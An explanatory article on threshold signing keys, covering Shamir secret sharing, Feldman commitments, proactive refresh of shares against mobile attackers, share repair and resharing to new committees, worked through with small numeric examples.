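# Refreshing the shares of a signing key and passing the key to a new committee

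## A signing key held in shares, and an attacker with years to collect them

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the owner of a particular key. The owner keeps one secret number, the signing key, and publishes a second number computed from it, the public key. A verifier is any program or device that has the public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to make them. Anyone who copies the signing key can sign anything in the owner's name, and those signatures will pass every verifier's check. If the owner loses the only copy, they can no longer sign anything.

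Splitting the key guards against both accidents. In threshold signing, several holders each keep one share of the signing key, and together they form a committee. In a t-of-n committee, any t of the n holders can sign but fewer cannot, and t is called the threshold. The corruption bound, c = t − 1, is the largest number of holders an attacker can control without learning the key. Verifiers only check an ordinary signature against one joint public key.

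To maintain a key that has to last for years, the holders can periodically replace all their shares without changing the key, which is called refreshing the shares. They can also create shares of the same key for another committee or with another threshold, which is called resharing. Neither operation changes the joint public key, so verifiers can keep using it.

### Splitting the key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the padlocks with a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1, but t − 1 points are not enough to determine it.

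To share a key, a dealer picks a random polynomial f of degree c whose value at 0 is the key, and gives holder 1 the value f(1), holder 2 the value f(2), and so on. No holder is numbered 0, because f(0) is the key. The arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than both the key and the number of holders, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime.

The running example uses numbers small enough to check by hand. The prime is 17, the key is 5, and the committee is 2-of-3, so c = 1 and the polynomial is a straight line. The dealer draws the random slope 3 and gets f(x) = 5 + 3x, so the shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers. The prime for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, has 76 digits.

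To recover the key, the participating holders multiply each share by a number called its Lagrange weight and add the results. The weight of holder i is the product of j / (j − i) over all the other participants j. If holders 1 and 2 take part, holder 1 has weight 2 / (2 − 1) = 2 and holder 2 has weight 1 / (1 − 2) = −1, which gives 2·8 − 11 = 5. If holders 1 and 3 take part, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2. Halving modulo 17 means multiplying by 9, because 2·9 = 18 leaves remainder 1, so these weights become 10 and 8. The sum is 10·8 + 8·14 = 192, which again leaves remainder 5. The weights depend only on who takes part, so anyone can compute them without knowing any of the shares.

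A thief who steals one share learns nothing about the key. Suppose the thief has holder 1's share, 8. The key could be 0 if the slope is 8, or 1 if the slope is 7. Each of the 17 candidate keys fits exactly one line through the stolen point, and all 17 are equally likely because the dealer drew the slope at random. Shamir's proof for the general case uses the same argument. Any guess at the key, together with c stolen shares, fixes exactly one polynomial, so the shares give no reason to prefer one guess over another, however much computing power the thief has.

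### Checking a share without seeing the others

A share is just a number, and a holder who receives a wrong one cannot tell. Suppose the dealer, through malice or a fault, sends holder 2 the number 12 instead of 11. Holders 1 and 2 would then reconstruct the key 4, holders 1 and 3 the key 5, and holders 2 and 3 the key 8.

Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, showed how each holder can check its own share without further communication with the dealer, where earlier schemes had needed an interactive proof. The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial, which is a value that fixes the coefficient and lets others check statements about it without learning it. Each commitment is a fixed public number g raised to the power of the coefficient, modulo a second prime.

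In the toy case that second prime is 103, chosen to fit 17 because 103 = 6·17 + 1, and g is 64. The powers of 64 modulo 103 cycle through 17 different values, so exponents behave like numbers modulo 17. The dealer publishes 64^5 = 93 for the key and 64^3 = 9 for the slope. Holder 2 computes 64 to the power of its share, 64^11 = 14, and compares that with 93·9^2, which is also 14 modulo 103. The two sides always agree for an honest share because multiplying powers adds their exponents, which makes the right-hand side 64 to the power 5 + 3·2. A false share of 12 would give 64^12 = 72, and holder 2 would reject it. For polynomials of higher degree, the check has one more factor for each additional coefficient.

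The first commitment is g raised to the power of the key, which is the joint public key in the signature schemes discussed here. In the toy case, the joint public key is 93. Anyone can also compute a public value for each holder's share from the same two commitments (13, 14 and 23 in the toy case), and later use these values to catch a holder who contributes a false share.

Shamir's shares alone hide the key from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but once the commitment 93 is public, an attacker can try exponents until one fits. This is quick with 17 candidates. At real sizes, the scheme relies on the assumption that nobody can feasibly recover the exponent, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. In *Proactive Secret Sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) regard this as acceptable where the value is public anyway, as a public key always is.

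The holders also have to see the same commitments. Otherwise, a dealer could send each holder a different false share with a list of commitments made to match it, and every check would pass. Protocols therefore assume a broadcast channel, which guarantees that all recipients get the same message.

The dealer still knows the whole key and has to delete it afterwards. Committees can avoid using a dealer through distributed key generation. Each holder picks a random number, deals out shares of it, and adds up the shares it receives. The key is the sum of all the random numbers, and nobody ever sees it.

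### Signing without putting the key together

Shamir's example of a shared signing key was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. A signing device takes any three cards, assembles the key, signs, and destroys the copy. The device holds the whole key while it signs, so a thief who controls it can steal the key without stealing any cards.

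Threshold signing avoids that moment. The key is a weighted sum of the shares, and some signature formulas use the key only inside a sum, so each holder can compute its own term and send in the result. Schnorr signatures are the simplest example. A single signer with key s picks a fresh random number r, publishes R = g^r, and feeds R, the public key and the message into a hash function, a fixed public scrambling rule, to get the challenge, a number e. The signature is R and z = r + e·s. The verifier accepts if g^z equals R multiplied by the public key to the power e.

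Suppose holders 1 and 2 of the toy committee sign a message, picking the random numbers 4 and 9. They exchange 64^4 = 61 and 64^9 = 8, whose product modulo 103 is R = 76. If the challenge is 6, holder 1 multiplies its share by its weight and the challenge, then adds its random number to get 4 + 6·2·8 = 100, or 15 modulo 17. Holder 2 does the same and gets 9 + 6·(−1)·11 = −57, or 11 modulo 17. The two results add up to 26, which is 9 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 5 and the random number 4 + 9 = 13 would also get 9, because 13 + 6·5 = 43. The verifier accepts because 64^9 and 76·93^6 are both 8 modulo 103. Neither holder has seen the key or the other's share, because the random numbers mask what they send.

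This stripped-down version is too weak for real use because attackers can forge signatures by running many sessions in parallel. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a version that resists those forgeries. Each holder contributes two random numbers and multiplies one of them by a factor computed from the message and everybody's commitments, which ties the contribution to a single session. The result still verifies like a single signer's signature. An attacker who corrupts up to c holders, and even the coordinator who collects the contributions, cannot forge a signature. A corrupt holder can still spoil a signing session by sending an invalid contribution, but the coordinator can then identify that holder.

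Threshold signing is moving towards official reference designs. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a formal request for proposals, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). By October NIST had collected 60 preliminary write-ups, including FROST, for signing and other operations on shared keys. NIST requires submitters to discuss how their schemes would recover from an attacker who moves from one party to the next.

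### An attacker who moves from holder to holder

Everything so far holds against an attacker who gets at most c shares. If the shares never change, that limit applies to the whole life of the key. In the toy committee, an attacker who steals the 8 from holder 1 this year and the 11 from holder 2 four years later can compute the key as 2·8 − 11, even if holder 1 discovered the first break-in within a day and repaired the machine.

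The usual remedy for slow leakage is to retire the key and issue a new one, which is often simpler than refreshing the shares if every verifier can receive the new key. Some verifiers, such as a chip that stores its public key in one-time fuses, cannot accept a new key. Herzberg and colleagues count signature and certification keys among the secrets that owners cannot always replace.

Early work on distributed protocols assumed an attacker who could corrupt only a limited number of machines over the whole run. Feldman distinguished an attacker who chooses the targets at the outset from one who chooses them as the protocol runs, but neither can corrupt more machines after reaching the limit. Ostrovsky and Yung removed this limit in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), allowing the attacker to corrupt every machine in the network at some point. They had in mind computer viruses and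 worms, which spread from machine to machine while administrators clean up behind them.

Ostrovsky and Yung model the attacker as a player with a fixed number of pebbles and unlimited computing power. At the start of each round, the attacker may place the pebbles on any machines, choosing them based on everything learned so far. While a pebble is on a machine, the attacker can read the machine's entire memory and control what it does. When the attacker moves the pebble away, the machine restarts from a clean copy of its software.

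Ostrovsky and Yung's defence is to keep re-randomising the stored shares, so that the attacker can't combine what it read in one round with what the next machine holds. This works only if restarting a machine removes the intruder. The restarted machine also needs fresh random numbers that the attacker can't predict from the machine's earlier state, or the attacker could calculate its new secrets. Machines must be able to erase old data, and Ostrovsky and Yung call protection against such an attacker impossible without that. The system must also detect infections as fast as they occur, or the attacker will end up with every machine at once.

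Shamir noted in 1979 that the dealer can switch to a new polynomial with the same key, and that frequent switches stop a thief from accumulating shares, because shares from different polynomials do not combine. But this requires a dealer who knows the key. Herzberg and colleagues showed how the holders can make the switch among themselves, and they lengthened the rounds to practical periods such as a day or a week.

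An epoch is the time between two successive replacements of the shares. For signing keys, a mobile adversary is an attacker who may compromise every holder over time, but no more than c in any one epoch. Herzberg and colleagues also require c to be less than half of n, so that enough honest holders remain to sign and to carry out the next refresh. They count a holder whom the attacker controls during a refresh as corrupt in both neighbouring epochs, because the attacker sees both the old share and the new one.

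### What a time limit buys

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret with a five-year lifetime. Refreshing its shares every week cuts the time an attacker has to break into t holders from five years to one week. How much this helps depends on how often break-ins succeed.

Suppose that each week an attacker has a 1% chance of breaching each holder in a 3-of-5 committee, independently of the other holders and weeks. (The 1% is assumed for the calculation; nobody has measured it.) Without refresh, the chance that a given holder is never breached in five years, or 260 weeks, is 0.99^260, or 7.3%, so the attacker gets that holder's share with probability 92.7%. The key stays safe only if the attacker gets two shares or fewer, which happens with probability 0.35%. The attacker gets the key with a probability of about 99.6%.

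With weekly refresh, and with full cleaning of every breached machine before the next epoch, the attacker needs three holders in the same week. There are ten possible trios, and each falls with probability of one in a million. That makes slightly less than one in 100,000 per week, and about 0.26% over the five years. Longer epochs lie in between:

| Time between refreshes | Chance of breaching a given holder in one epoch | Chance of losing the key in five years |
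|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 92.7% | 99.6% |
| 52 weeks | 40.7% | 86% |
| 4 weeks | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| 1 week | 1% | 0.26% |

Refreshing once a year achieves little at this rate of break-ins. Once the chance of a breach per epoch is small, shortening the epochs reduces the risk quickly. Going from four weeks to one makes each breach about four times less likely within an epoch, and three breaches in the same epoch about 64 times less likely. There are four times as many epochs, so the overall risk falls roughly sixteenfold in theory and fourteenfold in the table.

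An attacker who wants to destroy the key faces the same odds in this committee, because wrecking three of the five shares leaves two, one too few to sign. The 0.26% figure applies to sabotage if the holders also restore damaged shares in every epoch.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that intruders are removed before the next refresh, because an intruder still on a holder's machine can read the new share. If intruders are never removed, the chance of losing the key returns to 99.6%, however often the committee refreshes. If every intruder survives one refresh but is gone before the next, each breach exposes shares from two epochs, and the weekly figure rises from 0.26% to as much as 2%.

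The weakest assumption is that holders are breached independently. They may run the same operating system or signing software, buy hardware from the same supplier, or employ the same contractor to maintain it. Suppose that, in addition to the separate break-ins, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each week that a flaw common to all five holders gives an attacker every share at once. Over five years, this alone puts the chance of losing the key at about 23%, nearly ninety times the figure for independent breaches.

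Ostrovsky and Yung's model lets the attacker choose any targets, so it does not assume that break-ins are independent. It assumes only a limit on how many machines the attacker controls at one time, and a flaw shared by the machines lets the attacker exceed that limit. Shorter epochs do not reduce the 23%, because the whole theft fits inside one epoch. Using different software, suppliers and staff at each holder would reduce it.

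## Refreshing the shares within one committee

Holders can refresh their shares without a dealer because two sets of shares can be added together. If each holder adds its share of a second number to its share of the key, the results are shares of the sum. If the second number is 0, the sum is still the key, but every share is new. The refresh protocol that Herzberg and colleagues published in 1995 builds on this step, known as zero-sharing.

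### Adding shares of zero

At the start of each epoch, every holder draws c random coefficients and forms a polynomial of degree c without a constant term, so that its value at 0 is 0. The holder sends holder 1 the polynomial's value at 1, holder 2 the value at 2, and so on, and keeps the value at its own number. Each holder then adds the values it received and the one it kept to its old share. The sum is the holder's new share, and the holder erases everything else.

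The toy committee starts with the shares 8, 11 and 14. Suppose that holder 1 draws the polynomial 4x, holder 2 draws 9x and holder 3 draws 2x. Modulo 17, the sums are:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Value from holder 1 (4x) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Value from holder 2 (9x) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Value from holder 3 (2x) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| New share | 6 | 7 | 8 |

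The three polynomials add up to 15x. Adding this to the old line 5 + 3x gives 5 + 18x, which is 5 + x modulo 17. The new shares still give the key, since 2·6 − 7 = 5, and no holder had to compute the key during the refresh.

A thief who took the 8 from holder 1 before the refresh and takes the 7 from holder 2 afterwards gets 2·8 − 7 = 9, which is wrong. The thief cannot correct the error, because each of the 17 candidate keys is consistent with exactly one old line through the stolen 8 and exactly one new line through the stolen 7. The old slope and the change of slope are both random, so all 17 candidates remain equally likely. One honest dealer is enough to make the change of slope random, provided the thief does not know that dealer's polynomial, because adding a random slope to any other slope gives a random slope.

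Designers still use the same step. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) applies it to ML-DSA, a NIST-standard signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) uses it for a service in which several servers jointly apply a secret key to a client's input without seeing the input.

Sharma and Srivastava also deal with requests that arrive during the changeover. If holder 1 began a computation with its old share 8 and holder 2 completed it with its new share 7, the committee would be using the key 9. In PIVOT, each epoch has a certificate that lists the epoch number, the public key and the current commitments. Every request specifies one certificate, and each server checks that certificate before using its share. A request that spans the changeover fails and the client has to repeat it, but the servers do not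 have to switch at the same instant.

### Catching a false dealing

A cheater could deal 3 + 4x instead of 4x, which would change the key from 5 to 8. Once the others had erased their old shares, the committee could no longer make signatures that match the joint public key.

To prevent this, every holder publishes Feldman's commitments to its coefficients. Holder 1 publishes 64^4 = 61 modulo 103 for its slope of 4 and sends holder 2 the value 8. Holder 2 computes 64^8 = 13 and checks that it equals 61^2, which is also 13. Because 61^2 includes no factor for a constant term, a dealing can pass only if its constant term is 0. If holder 1 used 3 + 4x instead, holder 2 would receive 11, and the check would fail because 64^11 is 14.

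The holders also use these commitments to update the public record of the sharing. The old commitment to the slope was 9. Multiplying it by the three new ones, 61, 8 and 79, gives 64 modulo 103, which is 64^1, the commitment to the new slope of 1. The commitment to the key stays at 93.

Holders send their dealings over the broadcast channel, so that everyone has the same record if a dispute arises. Each holder signs one message containing the epoch number, the c commitments and a value for every other holder, encrypted with that holder's public key. In a 3-of-5 committee, this comes to 10 commitments and 20 encrypted values per refresh. A 34-of-100 committee broadcasts 3,300 commitments and 9,900 encrypted values.

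Some faults are visible to everyone, such as a wrong epoch number, a missing message, or two different messages signed by the same holder. A false value is harder to judge because only its recipient can decrypt it. If holder 2 finds that the value from holder 1 fails the check, holder 2 broadcasts a signed accusation. The accusation may itself be false, so holder 1 can defend itself.

Holder 1 answers the accusation by publishing the value it sent and the random numbers it used to encrypt that value. Everyone can then repeat the encryption with holder 2's public key and compare the result with the original broadcast. They also check the value against the commitments. If both checks pass, the committee marks holder 2 as bad. Otherwise, it marks holder 1 as bad. It also marks an accused holder as bad if that holder does not answer.

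Publishing the value does no harm. If the accusation is false, the attacker controls holder 2 and already knew the value. If it is true, the committee discards holder 1's polynomial anyway. Once they have settled all accusations, the honest holders have the same list of bad dealers, and they add up only the remaining polynomials. The key stays the same however many remain, because each polynomial equals 0 at 0. The committee also reports the bad holders to the system's administrators, who reboot the machines to remove the intruder.

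### Repairing lost and damaged shares

Refresh creates a new way to lose a share. A holder who misses one update comes back with a useless share, whereas a holder in an ordinary threshold scheme can go offline for a month and still have a good one. If holder 3 still had its old share of 14 while holder 1 had updated its share to 6, the two would incorrectly compute the key as 10·6 + 8·14 = 172, or 2 modulo 17. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1997), in the patent *Method and system for a public key cryptosystem*, warn that refresh without a way to recover shares strengthens a committee against some attacks and weakens it against others.

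A disk fault, or an intruder who alters a share after the update, can also damage the share without anyone noticing. To detect this, every holder keeps a list of the public values for all the shares, which are 81, 34 and 13 after the refresh in the example. At each update, the holders broadcast their signed lists and accept the majority value for each share, which is correct because fewer than half the holders are corrupt. A holder needs a replacement share if the public value it computes from its own share differs from the majority value. For example, if holder 3's share had changed from 8 to 10, holder 3 would compute 64^10 = 100 instead of 13.

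The other holders mask their shares with random polynomials that have the value 0 at holder 3's number, then send the masked shares to holder 3. Holder 3 can still work out its own share from these, but it can't work out the key, as it could from unmasked shares.

Suppose holder 1 draws 2(x − 3) and holder 2 draws 4(x − 3). They exchange values as in a refresh, and the masks add up to 6(x − 3). At holder 1's number this is −12, which turns its share 6 into −6, or 11 modulo 17. At holder 2's number it is −6, which turns 7 into 1. Holder 3 receives 11 and 1 and extends the line through them to its own number, which gives 2·1 − 11 = −9, or 8 modulo 17. This is the lost share, because both masks are zero at 3. If holder 3 tries to compute the key from 11 and 1, it gets 2·11 − 1 = 21, or 4 modulo 17, instead of the actual key, 5.

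Holder 3 can check that the result matches the public value, 64^8 = 13. The full protocol also verifies the masks and the masked shares, so corrupt holders cannot spoil the repair. Up to c other holders working together learn nothing about the recovered share.

In the patent, Herzberg and colleagues advise against restoring a share in public, even if an intruder has stolen and then deleted it, because there may be a second attacker who does not have it yet. It is also hard to tell whether a share was lost to a theft or a power failure.

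### Renewing the communication keys

The holders must also replace their encryption keys. An intruder who copied holder 2's share and private decryption key could leave the machine and still decrypt every later dealing meant for holder 2. To update the stolen share, the intruder would be missing only the value that holder 2 keeps from its own polynomial. In the toy committee, an intruder who also copied holder 1's decryption key could work out that value, because the 9 that holder 2 sends to holder 1 reveals the polynomial 9x.

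Each update therefore begins with every holder picking a new key pair for communication and broadcasting the public key, signed with its old private key. An intruder who has the old private key can also sign a public key in the holder's name, but the real holder still broadcasts its own. Two different keys with valid signatures prove that someone has stolen the old private key, so the administrators reboot the machine. The machine then generates another key pair internally, and the administrators install only the public key on the other machines, so they never handle a secret.

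This works only if the attacker cannot block the real holder's message. Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg (2000), in *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins*, consider an attacker who also controls network links and can cut holder 2 off, so that the other holders see only the rival key. If the attacker also replaced the other holders' public keys in holder 2's memory during an earlier break-in, the attacker can pose as the rest of the committee without holder 2 detecting it.

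In Canetti and colleagues' scheme, the committee uses a threshold signature to certify each holder's new communication key in every epoch. Every holder keeps the joint public key in read-only memory, so an intruder can't change it. Honest holders do not sign two different certificates for the same holder in one epoch, so the holder and an attacker can't both get one. A holder who fails to get a certificate raises an alarm.

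The scheme needs an honest majority and a limit on how many links the attacker tampers with, because an attacker who blocks every message can prevent recovery. An attacker who injects forged messages on too many links can stop holders from getting certificates, but those holders will raise the alarm. Canetti and colleagues could not guarantee an alarm if the attacker deletes or alters messages on too many links.

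### What the theorem requires

In a complete update, the holders renew their communication keys, repair bad shares and then refresh all the shares. The main theorem of Herzberg and colleagues covers an attacker who corrupts at most c holders in each epoch, where c is less than half of n. Such an attacker learns essentially nothing about the signing key beyond what the joint public key reveals, and cannot stop the honest holders from using the signing key. The 1995 paper states the theorem without proof.

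The theorem also assumes that the holders have a broadcast channel and a common clock, so that they all start the update together. Some later protocols don't need a common clock. Administrators must be able to remove an intruder once they detect it, and honest holders must erase their old shares and the values they received. The attacker must be unable to break the encryption, forge the holders' signatures or compute discrete logarithms.

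The theorem counts a holder whom the attacker controls during an update as corrupt in both neighbouring epochs. Nikov and Nikova (2005), in *On Proactive Secret Sharing Schemes*, show what goes wrong if such a holder is counted in only one. Suppose an attacker reads holder 1's share, 8, then leaves and controls holder 2 during the next update. Counting holder 2 only in the new epoch would give one corrupt holder per epoch, which is within the limit of c = 1.

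But the attacker sees that the values holder 2 adds to its share total 13. The sum of the dealt polynomials is a line through 0 that reaches 13 at x = 2, so its slope is 13/2, or 15 modulo 17. The update therefore added 15 to holder 1's share, changing it from 8 to 6 modulo 17. Together with holder 2's new share, this gives the attacker the key, since 2·6 − 7 = 5. In larger committees, c corrupt holders during an update can work out the whole update polynomial from the values they see and the fact that it is 0 at 0. With one old share from any other holder, the attacker can then compute that holder's new share and recover the key. The attacker only has to read data, without breaking the rules of the protocol.

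### Choosing the length of an epoch

An attacker who controls c holders during an update must not control any other holder in the epoch before or after it. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) conclude in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* that, in the worst case, the limit of c applies to any two consecutive epochs together. A committee that is confident of limiting break-ins to c holders in any two weeks should therefore refresh every week. If it refreshed every two weeks, it would need the same confidence over four weeks.

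Shortening the epochs also brings diminishing returns. Suppose administrators remove each intruder from a 2-of-3 committee after one day. The stolen share then remains useful until the next refresh, which comes half an epoch later on average. With weekly refreshes, the attacker has an average of 4.5 days from the start of the first break-in to start a second. Daily refreshes cut this to 1.5 days, but hourly refreshes only cut it to 24.5 hours. At that point, removing intruders faster helps much more than refreshing more often.

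A committee can refresh its shares as soon as it has expelled a known intruder, rather than waiting for the end of the epoch. The regular schedule then matters mainly for intruders who leave unnoticed.

The time an update takes also limits how short an epoch can be. The patent's design reserves time in each update for administrators to reboot up to c machines and reinstall their communication keys, and it assumes the whole update is short compared with the epoch. If those repairs take half a day, daily refreshes would violate that assumption. Break-ins would then often overlap with an update and count in two epochs.

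### Refresh against an attacker with unlimited computing power

Feldman's commitments hide the coefficients only from attackers who cannot compute discrete logarithms. Some cryptographers have looked for refresh protocols with information-theoretic security, meaning that they stay secure whatever the attacker can compute. The holders then need another way to check that a dealt polynomial equals 0 at 0. In several published protocols, that check revealed the new shares.

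These protocols share the key through a polynomial in two variables, f(x, y). In the simplest version, f is symmetric, meaning f(x, y) = f(y, x). The key is f(0, 0), and holder i receives the one-variable polynomial f(x, i). Holders i and j can check each other's data by comparing f(j, i) with f(i, j), which must be equal. To recover the key, the holders need only the values f(0, i), which work like ordinary Shamir shares. For example, 5 + 3x + 3y + 2xy gives the toy committee its original shares of 8, 11 and 14.

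Stinson and Wei proposed a refresh for this kind of sharing in 1999. Each holder dealt a symmetric polynomial d(x, y) with d(0, 0) = 0, and broadcast d(x, 0) so that everyone could check that d(0, 0) was zero. D'Arco and Stinson, in *On Unconditionally Secure Robust Distributed Key Distribution Centers*, pointed out that the broadcast defeats the refresh. Because d is symmetric, d(i, 0) equals d(0, i), which is what holder i adds to its Shamir share. If the broadcast polynomials add up to 15x, a thief who has holder 1's old share, 8, can add 15 to get the new share, 6. The thief can keep stolen shares up to date this way until it has t of them.

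D'Arco and Stinson tried to repair the protocol by no longer requiring f to be symmetric, so each holder gets two polynomials, f(x, i) and f(i, y). Nikov and Nikova showed that the attack still works, because the broadcast now reveals the change in f(i, 0), and the holders' values f(i, 0) are also enough to recover the key.

Another of their repairs multiplied a random symmetric polynomial by y. The product is always 0 at (0, 0), so nobody has to broadcast a proof that it is. But the product is not symmetric, so each holder had to store a running total of the random polynomials to keep the mutual checks working. Nikov and colleagues describe how an intruder can multiply this total by the holder's number and subtract the result from the current share to get the share from before the first refresh. An intruder who breaks into t holders once each, in any epochs, can therefore recover the key.

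Multiplying by x + y instead solves both problems, since the product is 0 at (0, 0) and symmetric. But the degree of the random part must then be one lower, so c corrupt holders could reconstruct it completely. The committee can therefore tolerate only c − 1 corrupt holders, or t − 2. For zero-sharing in this setting, Nikov and colleagues prove that n must be at least t + 2a, where a is the number of corrupt holders who actively cheat instead of only leaking data. The smallest committee that can tolerate one cheater is 3-of-5.

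Holders can also refresh their shares by re-sharing. Each holder deals out its own share as if it were a key, and every holder combines the pieces it receives using Lagrange weights. Nikov and colleagues broke two versions of this in the information-theoretic setting. In the simpler version, each holder ties its dealing to its existing polynomial so that the others can verify it. The weighted sum then leaves every value f(0, i) unchanged, so shares of 8, 11 and 14 would stay the same.

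In the other version, each holder deals a fresh random polynomial and proves that it contains the same share as the old one by broadcasting the difference between the two. A thief who has holder i's old polynomial can use these public differences to compute holder i's new share. Nikov and colleagues knew of no re-sharing protocol that avoids such attacks in this setting, and they left open whether their bounds for zero-sharing could be improved. If the attacker's computing power is limited, they find that re-sharing tolerates the full c corrupt holders and needs only n > c + a, so a 2-of-3 committee can survive one cheater.

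These attacks on the public checks do not work against the 1995 protocol, because its commitments contain the coefficients only as exponents. An attacker who could extract those exponents could compute the signing key from the joint public key, without the refresh messages.

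## Resharing to new holders or a new threshold under the same public key

A refresh gives every holder a new share, but the holders and the threshold stay the same. This is a problem for a key that must outlast the organisations that hold it. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of the United Nations, which began with 51 members and now has 193. If the founders had split a key 26-of-51, so that a majority could sign, any 26 of them could still sign today, though they would be only 13% of the membership, and the 142 later members would have no share.

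Adding shares of zero cannot bring in a new holder, who has no old share to add them to. The existing holders could raise the threshold by adding shares of zero from a higher-degree polynomial, but they could not lower it, because they would have to cancel the highest coefficient of a polynomial that none of them knows. Desmedt and Jajodia also consider an attacker who permanently takes over two holders. The remaining holders can leave those two out of the next refresh, but they may also need a different threshold if the attacker is close to taking over two more.

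Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol redistributes the shares without anyone rebuilding the key. The holders could instead send their shares to one machine, which would rebuild the key and deal out new shares, but Wong, Wang and Wing (2002), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems*, reject this because an attacker who controls that machine gets the key.

### Splitting each share

The protocol needs t old holders, each of whom splits its share among the new holders as if it were the key. The old holder draws a random polynomial whose constant term is its share and whose degree is one less than the new threshold, then sends each new holder the polynomial's value at that holder's number. Each new holder multiplies every piece it receives by the sender's Lagrange weight and adds the results to get its new share. The old holders then erase their shares and the pieces.

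After the refresh, the toy committee has the shares 6, 7 and 8 of the key 5. Suppose old holders 1 and 2 pass the key to a 3-of-5 committee. The new threshold is 3, so they need polynomials of degree 2. Old holder 1 draws 6 + 2z + 3z² and old holder 2 draws 7 + 5z + z². Their Lagrange weights are 2 and −1, as before. Modulo 17, this gives:

| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | New holder 4 | New holder 5 |
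|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece from old holder 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Piece from old holder 2 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| New share | 9 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 |

New holder 3, for example, computes 2·5 − 14 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17. (Some shares are equal only because the prime is so small.)

Any three of the new holders can recover the key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 have the weights 3, −3 and 1, which give 3·9 − 3·6 + 13 = 22, or 5 modulo 17. Holders 3, 4 and 5 have the weights 10, −15 and 6, which give 130 − 195 + 36 = −29, also 5 modulo 17.

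Old holder 3 did not take part, because two shares are enough to determine the key. But the new holders must all use pieces from the same two old holders. If old holder 3 had also sent out pieces, and one new holder had combined them with the pieces from old holder 1, that new holder's share would lie on a different polynomial from everyone else's.

### Why the key stays the same

The new shares lie on the weighted sum of the two polynomials that the old holders drew:

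2·(6 + 2z + 3z²) − (7 + 5z + z²) = 5 − z + 5z²

Modulo 17, this polynomial is 5 + 16z + 5z². Its constant term is 2·6 − 7 = 5, the same sum that recovers the key from the old shares.

Desmedt and Jajodia prove the general case by changing the order of a sum. Old holder i has share s(i) and Lagrange weight a(i), and sends the piece p(i, j) to new holder j, whose Lagrange weight is b(j). The key is the sum of a(i)·s(i) over the old holders, and each s(i) is the sum of b(j)·p(i, j) over any sufficiently large group of new holders. The key is therefore the sum of a(i)·b(j)·p(i, j) over all pairs of an old holder and a new holder from that group. For each new holder j, summing a(i)·p(i, j) over the old holders gives j's new share, and adding up the new shares with the weights b(j) gives the key.

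In the table, the first three pieces in the top row give 3·11 − 3·5 + 5 = 23, or 6 modulo 17, which is old holder 1's share. The first three in the second row give 3·13 − 3·4 + 14 = 41, or 7 modulo 17, which is old holder 2's share. Combining the rows first and then the columns gives the same total as combining the columns first and then the rows.

The new threshold can be higher or lower than the old one, because it depends only on the degree of the polynomials that the old holders draw. The proof also holds for any new holders, whether they are the old holders, a mixture of old and new, or five organisations that never had a share. Desmedt and Jajodia's proof also covers other ways of splitting a key, provided that the key is a weighted sum of the shares. A committee could therefore switch from requiring any two holders to requiring, for example, two engineers and an auditor.

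As in a refresh, the new coefficients (16 and 5 here) are random if at least one old holder is honest and the others choose their polynomials without seeing that holder's commitments. The old and new polynomials then have only the key in common, so old shares do not combine with new ones.

Suppose a thief has old holder 1's share, 6, and the shares 9 and 6 of new holders 1 and 2. For each of the 17 candidate keys, exactly one line fits the old share and one parabola fits the two new ones, so the thief cannot rule out any of them. Wong and colleagues prove the general case by counting. If t′ is the new threshold, the old and new polynomials have t + t′ − 1 unknown coefficients, counting the key they share once. An attacker with t − 1 old shares and t′ − 1 new ones has only t + t′ − 2 equations. The proof covers only the finished shares, so it does not apply to an attacker who is in both committees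 during the handover and also sees the pieces.

### Adding one holder by share recovery

A committee that only wants to add one member can do so with less work than resharing, because the procedure for restoring a lost share can also produce a share for a new member. The refreshed shares 6, 7 and 8 lie on the line 5 + x, so a fourth holder would get 9. The other holders keep their shares, and the joint public key does not change.

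But adding a member does not change the threshold either. The committee is now 2-of-4, and the number of pairs that can sign rises from three to six. If it grew to ten members this way, an attacker would still need to break into only two holders and would have 45 pairs to choose from.

Share recovery alone cannot remove a holder. If holder 1 leaves, its share, 6, still works with the other three shares until the remaining holders refresh without it. Recovery followed by a refresh can therefore replace a holder, as long as the threshold stays the same. A committee could replace all its members this way, but until the refresh, the old and new holders would all have shares on the same line. A 2-of-3 committee would temporarily become 2-of-6. With resharing, an attacker who steals one share from each committee still learns nothing about the key.

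### Consistent pieces of a wrong share

So far we have assumed that the old holders follow the protocol. To handle dishonest ones, Desmedt and Jajodia suggested that every old holder publish commitments to the coefficients of its polynomial, so that new holders can check their pieces with Feldman's method. In the example, old holder 2 publishes 34, 93 and 64, the commitments to 7, 5 and 1. New holder 3 receives the piece 14, computes 64^14 = 23 modulo 103, and checks that 34·93^3·64^9 is also 23.

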